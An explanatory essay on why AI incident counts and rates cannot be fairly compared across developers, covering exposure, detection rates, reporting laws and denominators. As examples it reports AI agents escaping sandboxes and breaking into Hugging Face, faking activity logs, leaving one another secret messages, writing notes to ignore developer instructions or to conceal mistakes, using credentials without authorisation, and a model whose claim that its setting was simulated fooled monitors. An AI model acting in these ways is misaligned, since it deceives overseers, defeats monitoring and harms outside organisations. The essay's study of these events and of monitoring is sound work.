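# Can incident rates be compared fairly across AI developers?

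## What an incident rate measures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or acted outside the limits its operator had set. AI developers, regulators and news organisations publish counts of these events. Some also publish incident rates, which divide the count by a measure of how much people used the system. Readers take both as evidence about which company is safer. Two examples published within days of each other in September 2026 illustrate how little readers can conclude from such figures.

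On September 26, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' most advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Four days earlier, Anthropic had released the model Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document describing how the developer tested the model and what it found. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed in the card that in 1.5% of test runs Opus 5.5 had tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach.

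The count combines events at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it cannot be used to rank one against the other. It also combines very different kinds of events. Some happened in real use and some in internal testing, and part of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. The total includes both successful and failed attempts to get past a guardrail. Most of the events had caused no known real-world harm, and Mills's sources thought the total could still grow a good deal.

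The 1.5% figure is better in some ways, because it describes a single model and has a denominator. But the denominator consists of adversarial experiments in which, as Anthropic emphasised, the model could not solve the task without leaving the sandbox. Asking Opus 5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet is a different kind of task. There is also no matching figure for OpenAI, which would require testing its models on the same tasks under the same conditions.

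The two figures do not conflict, either, because an alarming count and a reassuring percentage can describe the same behaviour. Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If a developer made a million runs and its model misbehaved in 2% of them, the developer would have 20,000 incidents to investigate.

Rates for one company's models also vary widely with the setting. Siren, a later Anthropic test, puts something useful just outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 reports results from monitoring everyday use by the company's own staff. The model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely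 to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). That is less than a hundred-and-fiftieth of the 1.5%. The ratio mostly reflects how differently the company arranged the two observations. It does not measure progress or decline, because the models differ, the behaviours overlap only in part, and a single run can contain many completions.

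Even a count that separates the companies can mislead. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions by which models had tried to compromise real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute's researchers traced all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors", so the number of separate events is smaller. The article also doesn't report how many times each model was run. If the Institute had run Mythos 5 eight or nine times as often as Sol, the two would have had about the same rate. Nothing in the article suggests that it did, but the count doesn't rule it out.

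### The terms

An *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in conversations, users, hours of agent work or, for self-driving cars, miles. A chatbot that cannot run commands cannot escape a sandbox, so its conversations do not count as exposure for a sandbox-escape rate. A developer that adds them to the denominator will lower the rate without making anything safer.

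A developer's *deployment mix* is the share of its use that comes from each kind of user, task and product. One company may sell mainly to programmers who let agents work unattended for hours, and another mainly to people who ask for recipes. The two companies have different opportunities for incidents, regardless of how well either model behaves.

The *detection rate* is the share of real incidents that a developer's monitoring or searching finds. Developers cannot rely on victims to detect the rest. PBS reported that when Anthropic told three outside organisations in July 2026 that its models had broken into their systems during tests, two said they had not previously detected the activity. Developers also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an incident that it found the following month. CTech, carrying reporting by Reuters, described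 OpenAI and outside experts going back through months of old logs to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. A developer cannot calculate its detection rate from its own records, because the denominator includes incidents it never found. It has to estimate the rate, for instance by planting known cases and counting how many its monitors catch.

A *reporting threshold* is the rule that determines which detected incidents a developer discloses. Two companies with different thresholds can publish different numbers from identical logs. The threshold may come from a law or from the company's own policy. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, for example, Anthropic announced a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

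### Four factors behind one number

These terms fit together in a short identity:

reported incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected × share reported

The true rate is the rate an observer who missed nothing would calculate. The share detected is the detection rate, and the share reported is the fraction of detected incidents that pass the reporting threshold. The identity holds by definition if every reported event meets the stated definition of an incident and the developer counts each one once. False alarms and double counting would add to the left-hand side.

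Because the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the published count tenfold. The developers in the table are invented. Developer A is the baseline, and each of the others differs from A in one factor.

| Developer | Agent runs | True rate | Share detected | Share reported | Reported incidents | Reported per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 10 | 5 |
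| B | 20 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 100 | 5 |
| C | 2 million | 1 in 100 | 5% | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| D | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| E | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 100 | 50 |

Developer A had 2,000 real incidents, found 100 of them and reported 10. Developers B, C, D and E each reported 100, so a journalist could fairly write in a headline that any of them had ten times as many reported incidents as A. But only C's systems go wrong more often than A's. B reported more because it has more customers, D because it looks harder for incidents, and E because it discloses every incident it finds.

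Dividing by exposure brings B's rate per million runs back in line with A's. It doesn't separate C from D and E, because the resulting figure is the true rate multiplied by the share detected and the share reported. A reader who sees only the last column would rank the careless, diligent and candid developers equally.

The factors can also work in opposite directions and reverse a ranking. For example, a developer with A's exposure and reporting threshold but half its true rate, which finds 40% of its incidents, would have 1,000 real incidents, find 400 and report 40. That is four times as many as A reports, even though the developer has half as many incidents per run.

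Estimating the true number of incidents from a published count is therefore uncertain. Suppose a company reports 10 incidents, and outsiders know only that it detects between 5% and 50% of its incidents and reports between 10% and 100% of those it detects. The true number could then be anywhere from 20 to 2,000. A more precise exposure figure would not narrow that range.

The true rate is not a pure measure of the model either, because it is an average over the deployment mix. With two kinds of use:

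true rate = (share of use of the first kind × its rate) + (share of use of the second kind × its rate)

The rates in that sum can differ widely. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. But when the same model worked through a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

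Suppose two developers both sell this model, and attackers make one attempt on each target. At the first developer, 5% of the attacks are aimed at graphical agents and the rest at constrained coding agents, so 0.89% of all attacks succeed. At the second, half of the attacks are aimed at graphical agents, and 8.9% succeed. The second developer's customers do suffer ten times as many successful attacks per attempt, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of agents attacked, since the model is the same.

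### Three questions that share a name

People who ask for a safety comparison may want to know whose model behaves better on the same task, whose products cause more harm per use, or whose products cause more harm in total. These questions can have different answers, and they require different evidence.

Testing models on the same task shows how the models themselves differ. Anthropic's September assessment makes this comparison, but only among the company's own models. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking exercise, Anthropic built a replica of the misconfigured exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Deployment mix cannot explain the gap, because every model faced the same exercise.

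A same-task test gives up breadth. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which they were, and Anthropic was cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. The company called building tests that are representative of behaviour in deployment "an open research problem". The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes extending the company's alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. A developer that adds harder tests may well see its measured rate rise even if its model stays the same or improves.

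Harm per use depends on the whole product, which includes the model and the filters, permissions and monitoring around it. These safeguards can make a large difference. Anthropic's models ran without the usual cyber safeguards in the tests that led to the break-ins. The company later found that the filters shipped with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and that the classifier that vets agents' actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. Such results describe the model and may overstate the harm that customers of the finished product would encounter.

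An unadjusted incident rate accurately describes what happened per conversation or per run, and for some purposes that is enough. But anyone who wants to conclude that one company's product is safer than another's has to remove the part of the difference in their rates that comes from who used each product and for what, using methods such as standardisation. The same adjustment is needed to compare how models behave on the same tasks using deployment records instead of a controlled test. Even then, the adjusted rates will reflect each company's safeguards as well as its model's behaviour.

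Total harm depends on scale. If a company's products cause half as much harm per use as a rival's but are used ten times as much, they cause five times as much harm in total. Adjusting total harm for mix or dividing it by exposure would be a mistake, because people are harmed just as much when they belong to a large or risky customer base. Both questions about harm also require some weighting by severity, which a bare count lacks. Mills describes an episode in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A tally can count that leak as one incident, the same as a failed attempt to get past a filter.

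Which question matters depends on the decision. A regulator choosing where to send its inspectors has reason to care about total harm, while one deciding whether a particular model is fit for release needs to know how it behaves on set tasks. Anthropic says it answers to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, among other regimes, so at least two governments have a stake in such figures. An insurer that covers a business against the mistakes of its AI agents would want harm per use, broken down by type of work and with a cost attached, because it has to set a premium for that business and not for the average customer. Companies buying AI systems have similar needs. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune column, urged all companies to rethink how they secure AI agents after OpenAI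 agents broke into another AI company. A bank choosing a coding agent needs the rate for coding agents in settings like its own, and a rate that averages over students' essays and holiday plans is of little use to it. Journalists have the widest choice of question but often the least information, since they must work with whatever totals and percentages companies release or sources pass on.

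## Deciding which events count and how hard each developer looked

To divide incidents by exposure, someone first has to decide which events count as incidents and then look for them. Governments and developers decide what counts under rules that only partly overlap.

### Five reporting rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists four kinds:

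- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
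- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply to an incident that causes no death, injury or enormous financial loss. The law requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though it encourages them for smaller models. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

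Outsiders will not be able to use these reports to rank companies. Developers and members of the public submit the reports confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report, but its information will be anonymised and aggregated.

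New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final version adopts some of California's key definitions. An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists essentially the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must also report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

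The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Act's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, adds deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that these include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, both counted from when the provider becomes aware of the event.

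OpenAI's own framework, published on September 16, 2026, has a much lower threshold. It covers misalignment, which it defines as a model pursuing objectives that its developer or user did not intend, whether in training, testing or real use. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks with different deadlines, and a right for employees to escalate a case to senior leadership if they are overruled. The framework favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. But it is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself, as *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes. OpenAI covers critical safety incidents in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so even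 one company has two thresholds.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Nearly the same events, on reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
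| EU AI Act | Serious incident | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a breach, 15 for serious harm |
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI chooses to disclose | The public | 6 business days if ready, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases |

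California's deadline runs from discovery and the European ones from awareness. A developer that never examines its logs never starts the clock.

### Two cases that fell through

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack. The nonprofit METR investigated and found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But at a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

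Nobody died or was injured, and no one has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves the deception clause, which is harder to apply. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. This is narrower than the exclusion described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the faked logs fall outside the exclusion. The developer would then have to judge whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two honest companies could reach different answers about identical logs.

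New York's definition contains a similar exception for evaluations, so the RAISE Act might not have covered the breach either. The European code fits the breach better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but a report under the code would go to regulators and would not add to a public count.

An event can fall below a reporting threshold and still matter a great deal. California officials would leave the Hugging Face hack out of the state's incident count, but the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it in November, alleging that the company's products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). By then, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

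In the second case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki for software developers as a message board, without breaking in. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web reports roughly 18,000. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

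OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The Next Web accepts that distinction but notes that the wiki episode doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European code's categories. SB 53 did not cover it either. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki episode for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with Hugging Face.

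OpenAI's public incident count rose by one because outsiders found the wiki, although the agents' behaviour had not changed. OpenAI then promised the disclosure framework, which lowered its threshold for disclosing later incidents. A rise in its count after September 2026 would therefore be hard to interpret, even when compared only with OpenAI's own earlier counts.

### What counts as one incident

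Developers can agree on a definition and still count differently, because they group events differently. At least three of the six reports OpenAI published with its framework each cover more than one occurrence. One describes an unreleased model in the Astra family that wrote itself notes to ignore developers' instructions; OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another describes similar notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training to conceal mistakes. Forlini says this happened "many" times. A third covers two occasions on which models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user.

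The remaining reports describe a model that fabricated earnings data after using exposed credentials without authorisation, agents that used an internal software repository as a message board, and agents that shared a workbook through public websites although their instructions limited them to local files. Each report covers a type of behaviour, and the six together cover more than 30 occurrences.

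Anthropic groups incidents by target and OpenAI groups them by behaviour, so Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's six are counts of different things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts four runs that attacked the same organisation as one incident, so its three incidents took place in six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Counting by run would give Anthropic seven incidents, and grouping by behaviour might give it fewer than four, because it found that recklessness and a biased reading of evidence recurred across the incidents.

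The companies also use different severity thresholds for what counts as an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that models had exploited various misconfigurations in their sandboxes without compromising anything outside them. It also says the company discarded three days of training in February after a model began addressing notes to an imagined reviewer. Anthropic discloses these events but does not count them among its incidents. Under OpenAI's framework, each could plausibly have been a separate report.

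The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, have struggled for years with how to group events into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. The same problem arises with a chatbot used by millions, because even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database's proposed solution is to record such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident. A developer can more simply publish the number of incidents, the number of runs involved and the rule it used to group them.

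### How Anthropic's count grew

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar events, and by the next day it had found three.

That search covered 141,006 runs, which Anthropic believed were all the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched much more broadly.

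| Stage | Transcripts searched | Known incidents of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 23 | A sample, for most evaluations | 0 |
| July 30 report | 141,006 | 3 |
| August | The same, plus the missed set | 4 |
| September report | About 481 million | 4 |

The incidents had all occurred before the first search began. A company that had the same models, tests and break-ins but never searched would have stayed on the top row and could have honestly reported zero incidents.

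Outsiders cannot easily tell that zero from a real one. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not show they had none. By September, Meta had also disclosed incidents, according to Mission Local. A ranking made in late July would have shown Meta with no incidents.

The September search is much better evidence than silence, and better than the July search. Anthropic scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

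Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the scan, but four is a small number. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The known incidents also all came from cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of misbehaviour. Because the scan started from signs of internet access, it could not be expected to find a model that hid its mistakes from a reviewer without going online, which is the sort of behaviour described in several of OpenAI's six reports.

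Readers also can't assume that a search misses incidents at random. Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the incident that concerned it most, which involved Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. If the most serious incidents are also the most convincing to a monitor, a detection rate measured on ordinary incidents will overstate the share of serious ones that are caught.

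People make mistakes when they review flagged cases. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real flaws in training environments as false positives.

The wider search also lowered the rate, from six runs out of 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) to seven out of 481 million (about 1 in 69 million). About 98% of the transcripts in the larger pool showed no sign of internet access, so adding them increased the denominator more than it increased the opportunities for a break-in. The lower rate does not mean that Anthropic's models became thousands of times safer between July and September.

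*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another search method, from OpenAI, in which a reasoning model looks for signs of misbehaviour in how users respond. It can find failures that nobody thought to define in advance. But it depends on users noticing something, so it can't be used on training runs, which have no users. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED.

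### Correcting for missed incidents and false alarms

Suppose Developer P has 10 incidents per million runs and finds 30% of them, while Developer Q has 6 per million and finds 90%. Both use the same definition and disclose everything they find. P reports 3 incidents per million and Q reports 5.4, so Q's published rate is 80% higher even though Q is safer.

The order reverses when the detection rates differ by a larger ratio than the true incident rates. P's true rate is 1.67 times Q's, and P finds 30% of its incidents. Q would look as bad as P if it found 50% of its own, which is 1.67 times P's 30%. Above 50%, Q would look worse than P, and the difference would grow as Q found more.

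If both detection rates are known, each figure can be corrected by dividing it by its detection rate, which gives 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 and 5.4 ÷ 0.9 = 6. But if P knows only that its detection rate is between 15% and 60%, it is unclear which developer is safer.

So far we have assumed that every reported incident is real. Automated searches produce false alarms too, and when incidents are rare, the false alarms usually outnumber them. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real incidents that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless transcripts that it does not flag.

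Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which sounds excellent, and run it on 10 million transcripts of which 1 in 10,000 contains a real incident:

- There are 1,000 real incidents, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
- There are 9,999,000 harmless transcripts, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 9,999.
- Of the 10,899 flags in total, about 92% are false.

A developer that published its flags as incidents would overstate its true rate almost elevenfold. A rival with identical models but a classifier with 99.99% specificity would have about 1,900 flags. The first developer would appear to have nearly six times as many incidents as the second, entirely because their classifiers differ.

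Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests for rare diseases. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published what is now the standard correction:

estimated true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if there were no real incidents. The denominator adjusts for the incidents the classifier misses and for the fact that a real incident cannot also be a false alarm. In the example, the share flagged is 0.10899%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.00899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.01%, the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

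The correction is unreliable when incidents are rare. It subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the specificity becomes a large error in the result. If the developer believes its specificity is 99.9% but it is really 99.89%, the formula gives 2.1 incidents per 10,000, more than double the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.91%, the estimate is negative.

Measuring the classifier's specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require the developer to run it on roughly 400,000 transcripts known to be harmless. The transcripts would also need to resemble the developer's real traffic. A classifier for hacking will raise more false alarms on requests from security researchers than on requests for recipes, so a specificity measured at one developer may be wrong for another.

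The formula is most useful for behaviour that is fairly common, or for showing that a raw count of flags cannot support a comparison. For rare events, having people check every flag is usually better. In the example, perfect reviewers would confirm 900 incidents and discard the other flags. Dividing 900 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 1,000 incidents. This calculation doesn't use specificity, although specificity still determines how much work the reviewers have. If the reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real incidents, the combined sensitivity falls to 81%.

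Sensitivity remains hard to measure because it depends on incidents that nobody has found. In the example, 100 missed incidents are spread over nearly 10 million unflagged transcripts. A reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them at random to expect to find one, so developers plant known cases instead.

Another approach is to run two different kinds of search and compare the results. Suppose a scan of network logs finds 40 incidents, a review of user complaints finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The scan caught 20 of the 30 incidents found in the complaints, which suggests that it catches about two thirds of all incidents and that the total is about 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, as they will when a model hides its behaviour well.

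### Counts built from press reports

Some public tallies use news coverage instead of developers' own searches. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AI Incident Database, it had more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 third-party reports. Its entries can describe an "alleged harm or near harm event", so they do not require proof that the AI system was at fault.

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the database's entries and breaks them down by alleged developer. In an earlier version, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10% of incidents since 2015 involving the ten most frequently reported developers. The tracker also reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents, so using these shares to rank OpenAI as the worst developer could be misleading.

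This is more than enough to change a ranking. Suppose a tally attributes 140 incidents to one developer, 100 to another, and 480 to nobody. If 41 of the 480 belonged to the second developer and none to the first, the order would reverse. We have no reason to expect the unknown cases to be distributed like the known ones. A journalist can easily name the developer of a famous chatbot, but it is harder to find out whose model produced a fake video or runs a customer-service agent that a retailer sells under its own brand.

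Press counts also rise with product use and media attention. The MIT Risk Repository notes that incidents associated with OpenAI rose dramatically in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many more people were using OpenAI's products and more reporters were writing about them, and a count of articles cannot separate these effects from a change in safety.

The press cannot learn of some incidents until the developer discloses them. Anthropic's break-ins could not have entered a press-based database before July 30, when the company disclosed them. Its candour led to articles, which can become database entries that count against it.

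Press-based databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and how, and for showing that a particular failure happened at least once. These uses don't require the press to report the same share of events for every company, but a ranking does.

### Whether more reports mean a better safety culture

If diligent and candid developers report more incidents, a reader might reverse the ranking and treat a high count as a good sign. Hospitals have several decades of experience with this idea.

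Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) examined medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. Units with stronger leadership and better working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected better-run teams to make fewer errors. The most likely explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes, while errors stayed hidden in units where nurses feared blame.

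Larger studies support part of this. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared reporting rates across English hospitals. Hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings, but the study found no apparent association between reporting rates and death rates.

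*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), by Howell, Burns and colleagues, found a similar result in a decade of English data. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer litigation claims, but reporting was not significantly associated with mortality or patient satisfaction. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is.

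Even a hospital with a good reporting culture may miss most of what goes wrong. In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared the notes of about 1,000 admissions at one English hospital with the reports that staff had filed. Staff had reported only about 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. When so few incidents are reported, a modest change in reporting habits could double the number of reports while care stayed the same.

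In aviation, incentives strongly affect how many incidents pilots report. US pilots who send NASA a confidential report of an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. This gives them a good reason to report, and has produced a rich collection of near-miss reports. But NASA warns against using the number of reports to infer how often such events happen, because reporting is voluntary.

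A high count seems to be weak evidence of openness and very little evidence about safety. A developer with many reports may be candid, have dangerous products, or both. The hospital studies do give a reason to be suspicious of very low counts from very active organisations. In AI, that suspicion should apply to large developers that report nothing and do not describe any search for incidents.

### What to ask each developer

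The first thing to request is each developer's definition of an incident, including how it groups events and which severity it leaves out. Developers can word their definitions alike and still count differently, so it helps to test the definitions on the same awkward cases. A regulator could ask every developer how many incidents it would record for the wiki, for 27 notes in which a model told itself to ignore instructions, and for four test runs that attacked one company. If the answers differ, the published counts differ by a similar factor.

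The next question is what share of traffic the developer searched. A useful answer gives the number of transcripts searched, the total they came from and how the developer chose them. Readers can estimate the incident rate in the remaining agent runs if the developer reviewed a random 10%, but not if it chose that 10% because customers complained. The search method also matters, since a scan for network activity and a scan for concealed mistakes will find different incidents in the same logs. Developers should answer this question even when they have found no incidents.

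The developer should also state its detector's sensitivity and specificity, and describe the traffic it used to measure them. If people review the flags, the developer should say whether it counted incidents before or after that review, and how often a second reviewer overturns the first reviewer's decision.

Finally, the developer should report how many planted cases its whole process found, from the automated scan to the person who makes the final decision. If it finds 45 of 50, its detection rate is about 90%, with some uncertainty because 50 is a small sample. Someone outside the search team should write the planted cases, and the team should not know which ones they are. The planted cases should include severe incidents and incidents in which the model gives a plausible innocent explanation, because Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that a detector may do well on simple cases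 but fail on these.

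## Choosing what to divide by

Two developers that count incidents the same way can still swap places in a ranking when the denominator changes. Suppose Developer A runs a chatbot and has 200 incidents in 100 million five-minute chats, while Developer B sells an agent and has 100 incidents in 5 million three-hour sessions.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 100 |
| Sessions | 100 million | 5 million |
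| Hours of use | 8.3 million | 15 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 2 | 20 |
| Incidents per million hours | 24 | 6.7 |

B looks ten times worse than A per session, but A looks 3.6 times worse per hour. Both calculations are correct. B's sessions last 36 times as long as A's, which more than offsets the tenfold difference per session. If B's sessions lasted 50 minutes, the hourly rates would be equal.

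Even if everyone agrees to divide by sessions, the ranking can change depending on which sessions are counted. Suppose all 300 incidents are unauthorised file deletions. All of B's sessions gave the model access to files, but only 1 million of A's 100 million chats did. If we count only sessions in which a deletion was possible, A has 200 incidents per million and B has 20. A's rate across all its chats was lower because it included 99 million in which no deletion could have happened.

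### Matching the unit to the harm

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", so the unit should track the opportunity for the harm in question. One test of a unit is whether doubling it, with everything else unchanged, would roughly double the incidents. The number of chats would be a poor unit for file deletions, for example, because twice as many chats about recipes would not lead to more deleted files.

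Mengesha and colleagues also offer a template for stating the choice openly: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For file deletions, the question might be "Among agent sessions that have permission to change a customer's files, how many delete something without authorisation per month?" For dangerous advice about self-harm, the opportunity is a conversation in which the user raises the subject. Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot builds up over time, so weeks of use per person would be more suitable.

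Therefore, no single denominator suits every kind of incident. A developer that publishes one overall rate is probably using the wrong denominator for many of the incidents it counts.

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Whom it flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | How often people ask the system for something | One message can start three hours of work | Chatbots with many short exchanges |
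| Conversation | A whole exchange, including harm that builds up over several replies | How long it lasted and what the model could do | Developers with many brief chats |
| User-week (one person active in one week) | How many people the product reaches | How much each person uses it | Products that people open briefly |
| Token (a word or piece of a word) | The volume of text a model processes | Whether the text led to anything | Models that write long reasoning before answering |
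| Completed task | Useful work delivered | Abandoned runs, and differences in task size | Developers whose customers set small tasks |
| Agent-hour | Time in which an agent can act unattended | How much it does in that time | Slow agents, and agents that spend time waiting |
| Consequential action (a payment, a deletion) | Moments when an agent can do damage | Harm from words alone, and the size of each action | Agents that take many small or unnecessary actions |

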